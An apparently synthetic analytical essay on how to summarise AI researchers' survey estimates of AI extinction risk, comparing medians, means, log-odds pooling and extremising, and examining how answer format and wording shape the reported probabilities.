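The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ. In the ten-person sample it is about 25.5 points, so the standard error is about 8 points, and the mean of 16.4% is very uncertain. If a thousand researchers answered in the same proportions, the standard error would drop to 0.8 points. The researchers would disagree as much as before, but the survey would measure their average precisely.

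In the ESPAI, too, disagreement on the general question barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but the much larger sample cut the standard error of the mean from about 1.8 points to 0.6. The error bars on the team's chart of the extinction questions show standard errors, so a reader could easily mistake the shorter bars for growing agreement. Grace and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in their chart of HLMI forecasts, explaining that the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions converged.

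When the median is a round number, sampling error can move it straight to another round number. A common way to estimate sampling error is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the answers already collected, allowing repeats, and recalculates the aggregate each time. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) cautions that in small samples the results for a median depend heavily on the gaps between the few answers near the middle. For the eleven-person sample, before anyone switches, the bootstrap gives a median of exactly 5% about 45% of the time and exactly 10% about 33% of the time. It never gives a value between the two, so describing the result as "5%, plus or minus a few points" would be misleading.

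A larger sample makes the median more stable only if the share of people at or above the higher of two common answers is clearly different from half. On the ESPAI's loss-of-control question in 2023, 51.4% of people answered 10% or more, only just enough for a median of 10%. If that is the true share among everyone who might have answered, there is about a one-in-four chance that fewer than half of another random sample of the same size would answer 10% or more. The median would then be lower, possibly 5%, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

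## Which summary should stand for the field

A journalist may want to know what a typical AI researcher thinks, a forecaster may want the best estimate of the risk, and a minister may have to decide whether to spend money on reducing it. They can all consult the same survey but may need different numbers from it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, say that a combined opinion can be defended on procedural grounds, as a fair representation of the people behind it, or on epistemic grounds, as a good reflection of the evidence. These grounds can support different weights when some people know more than others, because weighting everyone equally may be fair but less accurate than relying mainly on the competent.

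The journalist only needs a fair description. The forecaster needs some reason to think the answers are accurate, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The minister needs an estimate too, and has to consider the consequences of acting on a wrong one.

### The median as typical opinion

The median is a strong choice for describing opinion in the field. It is the middle answer whether or not any of the respondents can forecast, while the mean is higher than most of the answers.

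The median is also hard to distort. Even if some respondents misread the question, joke or exaggerate, and nobody can tell which ones, the median stays within the range of the sincere answers as long as those respondents make up less than half of the sample. Someone who believes 20% is already above the median and can't raise it by answering 90% instead. That change would raise the mean, by 3.5 points if 66 of the 1,321 respondents (5%) made it.

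Honest mistakes can distort the mean as well. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random error pushes an average towards 50%, because the scale stops at both ends. A person who believes 2% can err upwards by 50 points but downwards by only two. The median doesn't have this bias. Some of the gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% could therefore be noise, but it would take a lot of noise to explain the whole gap, since about a quarter of respondents answered 20% or more.

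The median also predicts how a vote would go. Suppose a precaution is justified only if the risk is above 8%, and researchers vote according to their own estimates. Just under half would vote for it, so it would narrowly fail. In general, a majority votes for a precaution only if the median is above the threshold, so the median is a natural choice for anyone who thinks each researcher should count as one vote.

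The median depends on how many answers fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If it lies between 7% and 10%, answers of 10% and 90% count the same, as do answers of 0% and 7%. Reporting the quartiles as well mostly fixes this when the aim is to describe opinion. The problem is more serious when the aim is to estimate the risk, because the difference between 10% and 90% is a large part of what a forecaster wants to know about.

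### The mean and the chance of being right

The argument for the mean is that it gives the right probability if one of the n respondents has the right model of the risk and all are equally likely to be that person. This follows from the law of total probability, which weights each answer by the chance that it is the right one:

P(catastrophe) = P(respondent 1 is right) × x₁ + … + P(respondent n is right) × xₙ

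If everyone has a 1/n chance of being right, the result is the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* includes the easily overlooked condition that you still have no idea who is right after seeing the answers.

A commenter on the essay objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. The tenth answer is easy to recognize as wrong because the odds of a lottery are well known. Another commenter replied with an example in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and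 says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can get both right.

There is no agreed method for calculating the probability of extinction from AI, so neither an estimate of 40% nor one of 0.1% discredits a researcher in the way that putting the chance of winning the lottery at 1 in 10 discredits a player. That is a reason to start by weighting researchers' estimates equally, but a fairly weak one, because it rests on not knowing who is reliable.

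The conclusion doesn't require all respondents to be exactly equally likely to be right. Suppose the high-estimate minority on the general question averages 31% and everyone else averages 3%, which fits the published figures. The next table shows the weighted mean if each member of the minority is more or less likely to be right than each other respondent.

| Chance that a member of the minority is right, compared with another respondent | Weighted mean |
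|---|---|
| Twice as high | 20.9% |
| Equal | 16.2% |
| Half as high | 11.6% |
| A quarter as high | 8.1% |
| A tenth as high | 5.3% |

To get down to 5%, you would have to think that a researcher in the minority is less than a tenth as likely to be right as one outside it. Some people may think that, but they would need a good argument for it.

The assumption that exactly one respondent has the right model is more doubtful. Each researcher may instead hold part of the evidence, in which case the right answer can lie outside the range of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* concedes this with an example. Two experts start at 50%, and each moves to 25% after finding independent evidence. Their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%.

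A card game shows the same problem more clearly. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Players A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. If either held the king, they would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win, yet every aggregate described so far would give 50%.

AI researchers probably aren't much like the card players. Much of the relevant evidence is in published papers and in systems that anyone can use, so researchers likely disagree mostly about how to interpret it. If so, the mean is a reasonable but rough way to allow for not knowing whose interpretation to trust.

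### What a decision-maker stands to lose

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution that costs 8 units would certainly prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of the catastrophe. The precaution is therefore worth buying if we use the mean of 16.2%, which gives an expected loss of 16.2 units, but not if we use the median of 5%, which gives 5 units.

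A decision-maker could instead calculate the expected loss from each researcher's estimate and average the results. This also gives 16.2 units, because expected loss is proportional to the probability. Using the averages above, the high-estimate minority accounts for 14.6 of those units.

If the average estimate outside the minority fell from 3% to 0.3%, the expected loss would still be 14.7 units and the decision would be the same. If the minority's average fell from 31% to 15%, the expected loss would be 8.6 units, and the precaution would barely be worth taking. Someone making this decision therefore has much more reason to examine the high estimates than to find out whether the sceptics mean 3% or 0.3%.

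Real precautions remove only part of a risk. A precaution that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth 1.6 units at the mean and 0.5 at the median, so neither figure would justify paying 8. The most that anyone should pay would still be about three times as high at the mean as at the median.

The calculation favours the mean because the loss is proportional to the probability, which isn't true of every decision. Suppose two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. Its expected lifespan is 10 years on the first estimate and 1,000 years on the second, an average of 505 years. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 5.05% a year and a lifespan of only about 20 years. It is safer to calculate the quantity that matters from each expert's estimate and then average the results. The ESPAI's questions concern a single catastrophe, for which both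 procedures give the same result.

### What the theory of opinion pooling supports

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear opinion pool. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1961 paper by Stone and describes averaging as still the most popular way to combine expert forecasts. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which for a yes-or-no question with equal weights is the geometric mean of the odds. By 1986, when *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek) reviewed the field, there were enough competing methods to need a taxonomy.

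The usual way to choose between them is to write down conditions that a good method should meet and prove which methods meet them. The best-known result for the linear pool comes from Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981. As Dietrich and List present it, the theorem has two conditions:

- The combined probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event.
- If everybody has the same opinions, the combined opinion is the same too.

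With three or more possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only methods that meet both conditions and always produce coherent probabilities.

McConway showed that the first condition is equivalent to marginalisation, under which adding or removing other events doesn't change an event's combined probability. On the ESPAI's long-run impact question, for example, an analyst can combine respondents' answers for all five outcomes and then merge the four that aren't extremely bad, or merge those four for each respondent before combining. With a linear pool, the probability of the extremely bad outcome is the same either way.

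The geometric mean of odds fails this test. In the earlier example of three experts and three outcomes, it gave 32.5% to each outcome. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which raises each to 33.3%. The essay's author replied that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

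The theorem doesn't rule out the median for a single yes-or-no question, because it applies only when there are at least three outcomes. But the general and loss-of-control questions together have three outcomes: catastrophe through loss of control, catastrophe from another cause, and no catastrophe. The medians for these three don't have to add up to 100%.

Dietrich and List accept the theorem but think it justifies linear pooling only on procedural grounds. They doubt, for instance, that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probabilities people give to "snow or wind", when those people also have separate opinions about snow and about wind. For epistemic purposes, they prefer a condition called external Bayesianity, which requires the result to be the same whether people update on new evidence before their opinions are pooled or the pooled opinion is updated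 afterward.

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, and both then see evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayesian updating multiplies each researcher's odds by five.

| Method | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Mean | 37.0% | 30.2% |

The order doesn't affect the geometric mean, but it changes the mean by almost seven points. Dietrich and List note that this could let someone manipulate a group by choosing when to disclose information.

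Other methods besides the geometric mean have this property, though people sometimes say it is the only one. Genest proved a uniqueness result in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, but it depends on certain regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish later described every method that qualifies in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Dietrich and List explain that these include versions whose weights vary with the opinions being combined, and conclude that the extra conditions singling out the ordinary version are technical and not very compelling.

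A defender of the mean can also say that the weights should change when the evidence comes in. In the example, the researcher at 20% thought the new evidence 1.73 times as likely as the researcher at 1% did, and so has earned more trust. If that researcher gets 1.73 times the weight after the update, the mean is 37.0% in both columns. The mean therefore handles evidence correctly if we assume that one of them is right and reweight them by how well they predicted the evidence. I find it hard to see external Bayesianity as a decisive objection to the mean.

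External Bayesianity also assumes that everyone has the same information. Dietrich and List argue that if people have private evidence, one should multiply their probabilities instead of averaging them. If each expert on a panel has separate evidence for raising their estimate to 90%, the group as a whole has reason to go above 90%.

### The record of the geometric mean of odds

The practical case for the geometric mean of odds comes from questions whose answers are now known. The table compares three aggregates on 899 such yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

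| Aggregate | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean scores best and the mean worst in every column, but the gaps are small. With equal weights, replacing the mean with the geometric mean improves the Brier score by 0.008. Giving recent forecasts more weight improves the score by 0.013 to 0.016 for every aggregate, so the weighting matters more than the formula.

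Other tests mostly point the same way. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (2014), Turner and colleagues corrected each person's forecasts for habitual over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging, though some of that gain came from the correction. In a 1978 experiment with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, the mean and the geometric mean did about equally well, perhaps because the individual answers all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two methods rarely differ much.

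### Extremising

The geometric mean usually lies closer to 0% or 100% than the mean does, which may be why it scores better. Forecasters as a group are often underconfident, and any method that gives bolder forecasts will then tend to do well. Some analysts make the combined forecast bolder on purpose, which is called extremising:

extremised odds = (combined odds)^a, with a greater than 1

Baron and colleagues give random error as one reason to move a mean probability forecast closer to 0 or 1. Another is that each forecaster has only part of the group's information and so gives a cautious estimate.

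On the 899 Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more, the best choice of the extremising parameter *a* lowers the Brier score to 0.111 for the geometric mean and 0.112 for the mean. The gap was 0.006 before extremising, so most of the geometric mean's advantage seems to come from giving more extreme forecasts.

Those values of a were chosen with hindsight, and a poor choice can make a forecast worse. In a similar test, a value of 2.5 gave a worse log score than no extremising. The right value also changes over time. By one measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards, which left much less to correct.

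For extinction, it is unclear whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate. With a = 1.5, the formula lowers the ESPAI's mean from 16.2% to 7.8% and its median from 5% to 1.2%, because it moves forecasts away from 50%. A refined version moves them away from a baseline, such as the share of similar questions that turned out "yes". With a baseline of 1% and the same value of a, the median rises from 5% to about 11%. On Metaculus, a baseline of 36%, the actual share of "yes" outcomes, worked better than 50%, but there is no such share for human extinction.

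### Whether the record carries over to extinction

The Metaculus test used a scale from 1% to 99%, so it can't show how well the geometric mean works with answers of 0%, which are common in the ESPAI. Its forecasters also had practice, feedback and the chance to revise their forecasts as an event approached. The ESPAI's respondents entered a number for an event that their work had given them no practice in predicting.

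The main issue is whether extreme answers come from people who know more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same process but stop at different, unknown times. Those who stop later know more, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. Many Metaculus questions probably work like this, since the answer becomes clearer as the deadline approaches.

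It is much less clear that a researcher who gives extinction a 0.1% chance knows more than one who gives it 5%. The first may have studied the arguments and found them weak, or may have barely considered the question. Without evidence that the very low answers are better informed, the record on resolved questions is a poor reason to let them lower the estimate.

Waiting for the outcome won't settle which summary is better either. On the hundred-year question, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. If humanity doesn't survive the century, there may be nobody left to check these figures. If it does, survival will have had a probability of 95% according to the median and 85.6% according to the mean, so the outcome will favour the median by a factor of only 1.11.

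### The survey's own choice for timelines

The ESPAI's best-known figure for risk is a median, but its best-known figures for timing come from a mean. Each respondent to the timing questions gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then average the curves, so the combined probability for any year is the mean of the individual probabilities. This method gives the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

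In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data using medians. He also merged the HLMI and full-automation questions, which he regards as two versions of one question, and used curves that pass exactly through each respondent's answers.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
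| Earlier method, HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The table's rows differ in more than the choice of aggregate, so they don't isolate the effect of using medians. Adamczewski rates that effect as high and the effect of the new curves as minimal. In his direct comparison, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so its forecast is concentrated in a shorter period.

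Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging years doesn't work, because they have no upper limit. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, their median answer was 70 and their mean was about 784,000. The geometric mean of odds wasn't usable either, because for nearly every year many of the curves were practically at 0% or 100%. Limiting all probabilities to between 10% and 90% solved that problem and gave roughly the same forecast as the mean, but he considers such a severe limit hard to defend.

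The raw answers about full automation have a familiar shape:

| Full automation of labor | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| Within 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
| Within 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |

The mean is two and a half times the median at 50 years and six times at 20 years. A mean far above the median therefore occurs both on questions about catastrophe and when researchers in the same field estimate the chance of an economic milestone that most respondents consider unlikely within the period.

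Using a mean for dates and a median for risk can reasonably be defended when the probability of HLMI by a given date is near 50%, but not for early dates, when it is much lower. Random error inflates a mean most when the true probability is low, and has little effect near 50%. For HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 50% and the mean was 54.6%, so the choice hardly matters there. But Grace and colleagues also report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and at that end of the curve the high answers raise the mean considerably. For HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

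Anyone who quotes the 10% chance by 2027 next to the 5% risk of extinction is therefore letting the high answers fully affect the timing figure but barely affect the risk figure. AI Impacts publishes both the median and the mean for the risk questions, so readers can avoid this by using the same aggregate for both figures. Adamczewski is most confident about a different change, showing the middle half of the answers alongside any single figure. That range runs from 1% to 60% for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, and would run from about 1% to about 20% for the general question about extinction.

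## Whether the high answers mean what they say

Using any of these aggregates assumes that a researcher who types 20% believes something close to 20%. The ESPAI's results give some reason to doubt this. On its timing questions in 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities, which are two ways of describing the same belief. Grace and colleagues found that answers in the first format put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while answers in the second put it 17 years away. The worst outcome got an average of 9% on the long-run impact question and 16.2% on the general question, although both were answered by the same pool of people.

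Some respondents also struggled with probabilities. On the timing questions, 206 of 2,752 people (7.5%) gave at least one set of answers in which the probabilities fell when they should have risen. Grace and colleagues excluded those answers but kept the same people's answers about extinction, because a single number can't be checked for this kind of inconsistency.

### From 9% to 16.2%

One possible cause of the gap is the answer format. When people divide probability among listed categories, they tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this tendency even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject. Showing several probabilities together can have other side effects. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical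 experts who had to mark several estimates on one line and appeared to space the marks so that they looked neat.

With five categories, equal shares are 20% each. A question about a single event has two categories (it happens or it doesn't), so equal shares are 50%. Both formats should therefore push a low estimate up, and the general question should push harder. Suppose each average is a mixture of the group's real belief, b, and the equal share, which gets a weight of w:

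long-run impact: (1 − w) × b + w × 20% = 9%

general: (1 − w) × b + w × 50% = 16.2%

Solving these gives a w of 24% and a b of about 5.5%, so on this account even the 9% is too high. The account can't be true of every respondent, because a 24% weight on the equal share would put everyone's answer to the general question at 12% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. The pull toward the equal share would have to be strong for some respondents and absent for others. The calculation also treats the format as the only cause of the gap, but the two questions differ in other ways.

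The two questions cover different events. The long-run impact question assumes HLMI, which should usually raise the answer, but a catastrophe caused by weaker AI before HLMI existed would count only under the general question. A researcher who mainly worries about terrorists using fairly ordinary AI tools to design a virus could therefore give the general question the higher number without contradiction.

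The phrase about disempowerment may have a similar effect. A future in which machines run everything and look after people well is arguably "permanent and severe disempowerment", but some researchers would call it "on balance bad", or even good, rather than "extremely bad".

None of these explanations accounts for the 2022 results. The wording and format were the same that year, but the means were 14% and 15.7%, less than two points apart. Few people answered the general question in 2022, but a gap as large as the one in 2023 would still have been surprising. Something that changed between the two surveys probably contributed. In 2023 the team added questions about other risks, and AI Impacts explains that half of the respondents read about harms such as misinformation and inequality before the long-run impact question. One guess, which is easy to check, is that thinking about those harms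 led some respondents to move points from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad".

| Possible cause of the gap | What would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Dividing 100% among five outcomes | Asking a random half for the worst outcome alone, as one number |
| Catastrophes that come before HLMI | Asking a random half the general question about HLMI only |
| The word "disempowerment" | Asking one group about extinction and another about disempowerment |
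| Reading about other harms first | Comparing respondents who saw those harms first with those who did not |

The last comparison can use the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues have released. The others require a new survey, because the direct questions all use the single-number format and the word "disempowerment".

Estimates depend on the period as well as the outcome. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, 22 people with opposing views on AI risk spent weeks examining each other's arguments. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. For a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of half the human population along with a large drop in wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. The ESPAI's general question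 has a broad outcome and no time limit, so somebody who answers 20% could in principle agree with these sceptics. But a limit of 100 years lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, which suggests that most respondents either expected any catastrophe fairly soon or paid little attention to the limit.

### The "1 in X" experiment

A more radical doubt is whether people can express very small probabilities as percentages at all. The main evidence comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the report on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. The tournament brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (FRI, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). For comparison, the team surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public.

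When the public answered in percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. People from the same sample then answered in a different format. They saw about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in X in a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

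A few confused people could not have produced a median of 1 in 30 million, because at least half of the answers must be that low. A small group can distort the results of some other probability studies. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers had largely driven a reported bias.

The cause of the fall is less clear, because the team changed both the format and the examples. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately, with some people seeing rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others answering in the "1 in X" format after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die. FRI's own follow-up points to the examples. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *#200 – Ezra Karger* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger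 said that when the team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

The lower answers aren't obviously better. Taken literally, the typical answer from the public means that AI is less likely to cause extinction this century than a given baby is to become president. Few people can have a considered view that precise. The "1 in X" format can also mislead, because a higher risk has a smaller X. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500. The most likely explanation for the experiment's results is that many people meant "very unlikely" both times and looked for a number that sounded right on the scale they were given.

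Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not tried it on its own experts or superforecasters either. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but noted that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be large. If it shrank to three orders of magnitude, an answer of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

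Better methods may be coming. The Forecasting Research Institute listed finding them as one of its research topics in 2023. Karger described an experiment that scores different formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Some formats were producing more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part so far.

### Could 5% mean one in a million?

In October 2025, Katja Grace replied to this concern in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She also points to the rest of the distribution. It would be odd, she argues, if answers of 10% and 50% were also failed attempts to write tiny numbers, and just as odd if the true distribution had many answers above 10% but few around 5%.

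Her first argument deals with rounding, which I don't think is the main problem. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that some people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" and express this with very different numbers depending on the format. Such a person starts with the phrase, not with a number like 0.0001%, and then needs a percentage to go with it, for which 5% is a reasonable choice. Elsewhere in the 2023 questionnaire, some respondents chose from labelled ranges in which "very unlikely" meant anything below 10%, a range with a midpoint of 5%.

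People give surprisingly large percentages for things they presumably consider rare or unlikely. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) says that literally nobody believes the result of a poll, often shared online, in which Americans supposedly estimated that a fifth of the population is transgender. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI causing extinction before putting the chance at about 15%. That answer would have put her in the high-estimate minority in the ESPAI.

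Grace's second argument is much stronger. Someone who answers 15% to sound optimistic may really believe 3%, but it is hard to imagine that they believe one in a million. To dismiss the minority, you would have to assume an error that large for nearly half of the sample, including the quarter who answered about 20% or more. These respondents have quantitative training, and the questionnaire labelled 10% to 40% simply "unlikely". I expect answers at this level to be typically off by a factor of a few.

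Questions that didn't ask for percentages also suggest that many researchers take the risk seriously. One presented eleven scenarios, including a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. For each one, more than 30% of respondents said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. This is only a partial check, because the answers don't show whether respondents were concerned about likelihood or severity. Another question points the other way. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

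Grace adds that researchers who have thought more about the social impacts of advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher estimates, even though they should have come across more examples of rare events. This is weaker evidence, since people who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about the subject.

### Answers of 50%

Some high answers may not be probability estimates. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, studied surveys in which people could write any probability and an unusually large number wrote 50. They concluded that many of these people were using "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech for not knowing. Respondents to the ESPAI's direct questions could do the same. "Fifty-fifty" is a less natural reply to the long-run impact question because it has five outcomes.

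A survey can discourage people from answering 50% to mean "I don't know" by explaining the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely to happen or not. That should help people who would otherwise use the number loosely, though some who don't know will still have no other way to say so.

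A researcher who types 50% to mean "I don't know" still isn't confident that humanity will be fine, so counting the answer as 0% would be a bigger mistake than counting it as 50%. It is safer to leave these answers out and see whether the results change.

### What errors do to the median, the mean and the minority

The next table applies several possible errors to the general question. It assumes that the 45th percentile is still 5%, the figure AI Impacts reports for the three direct questions combined. The share of respondents who answered 50% to mean "I don't know" is invented, and the random answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

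| Assumption | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meant what they typed | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Every answer below 10% meant practically zero | About 0% | At least 13.4% | 47% |
| 7.5% answered at random, and we remove them | 5% | 13.5% | 44% |
| 10% typed 50% for "I don't know", and we remove them | 5% | 12.4% | 41% |
| Everyone meant half of what they typed | 2.5% | 8.1% | A quarter or more |
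| Every answer shrinks by a factor of 600,000 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 0% |

If respondents who answer 5% mean "practically zero", the median falls to practically zero, but the share giving high estimates stays the same and the mean drops by less than three points. People usually raise this objection against the 5% headline figure, and it works there, but it does little to weaken the claim that a large part of the field gives high estimates.

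Loose answers of 50% inflate the mean but don't change the median. Removing them shrinks the high-estimate minority, but we would have to remove many to bring it much below 40%.

The size of the minority is most sensitive to modest exaggeration by everybody, because so many of its members answered 10% or just above. If people typed twice what they believed, those who answered 10% or 15% would really believe 5% or 7.5% and would no longer count as part of the minority. It could then be half its apparent size without anyone having made a gross error.

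### Objections to the questions themselves

Some researchers object to the ESPAI's questions on other grounds. Scientific American interviewed two of them for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also said almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

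Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asks about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the hypothetical AI could do, or when it would exist. In his view, such vague speculation distracts from more urgent problems.

The published answers partly test these objections. Only the long-run impact question requires respondents to assume HLMI, and its mean is the lowest of the four, so that assumption can't explain the high averages on the direct questions. The loss-of-control question names a cause, though a broad one, and respondents gave it higher probabilities than the general question. A detailed scenario with a date and a list of capabilities might lower the probabilities, but the ESPAI has never included one.

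Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. He is surely right, since most people who spend a quarter of an hour on a long questionnaire are reporting an impression. That weakens the answers as forecasts much more than as a record of opinion. Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey on it. Respondents' impressions are enough to answer that question.

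### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

A different approach is to let researchers name their own concerns. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the ESPAI for asking researchers to predict catastrophes, which they think hides the variety of opinion in the field. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take their survey and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They assigned each of the 3,718 written answers to up to three of 51 categories.

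| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The team coded about 126 people's answers as existential risk. The figure depends on which categories are counted, since someone worried about AI that humans can't control may well have an extinction-level outcome in mind but would appear under "alignment and control". Adding the last five rows gives 12%, which is an upper limit for this group of worries because some answers have more than one code and many concern much milder problems.

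The 3% and the ESPAI's 47% come from questions that measure different things. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. Similarly, most people are certain that they will die one day, but few would name that as their main worry this week. The open question also allowed only one answer, and answers varied so much that even the most common worry got barely a tenth of the total.

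ESPAI respondents show the same pattern. In one survey, 47% of those asked gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. In the same survey, 86% of those asked about false information, such as deepfakes, said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and no other scenario scored higher. The public is similar. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the median American put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at around 15%, but polls show that the public is much less worried about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

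O'Donovan and colleagues' result counts against some readings of the high estimates. In one sample, 47% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and in the other, at most 12% name that risk or anything close to it as their main worry. If the two samples held similar views, roughly three quarters or more of the high-estimate minority worry more about something else. So do at least half of those who answer about 20% or more, who make up a quarter of researchers. This would be surprising if they saw a real chance of everyone dying in their lifetime and felt about it as one would expect. Many of the high estimates are probably loosely held, or concern a distant future, or refer to something less terrible than extinction.

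Scepticism about very advanced AI explains only part of this. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, is inevitable. Only 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

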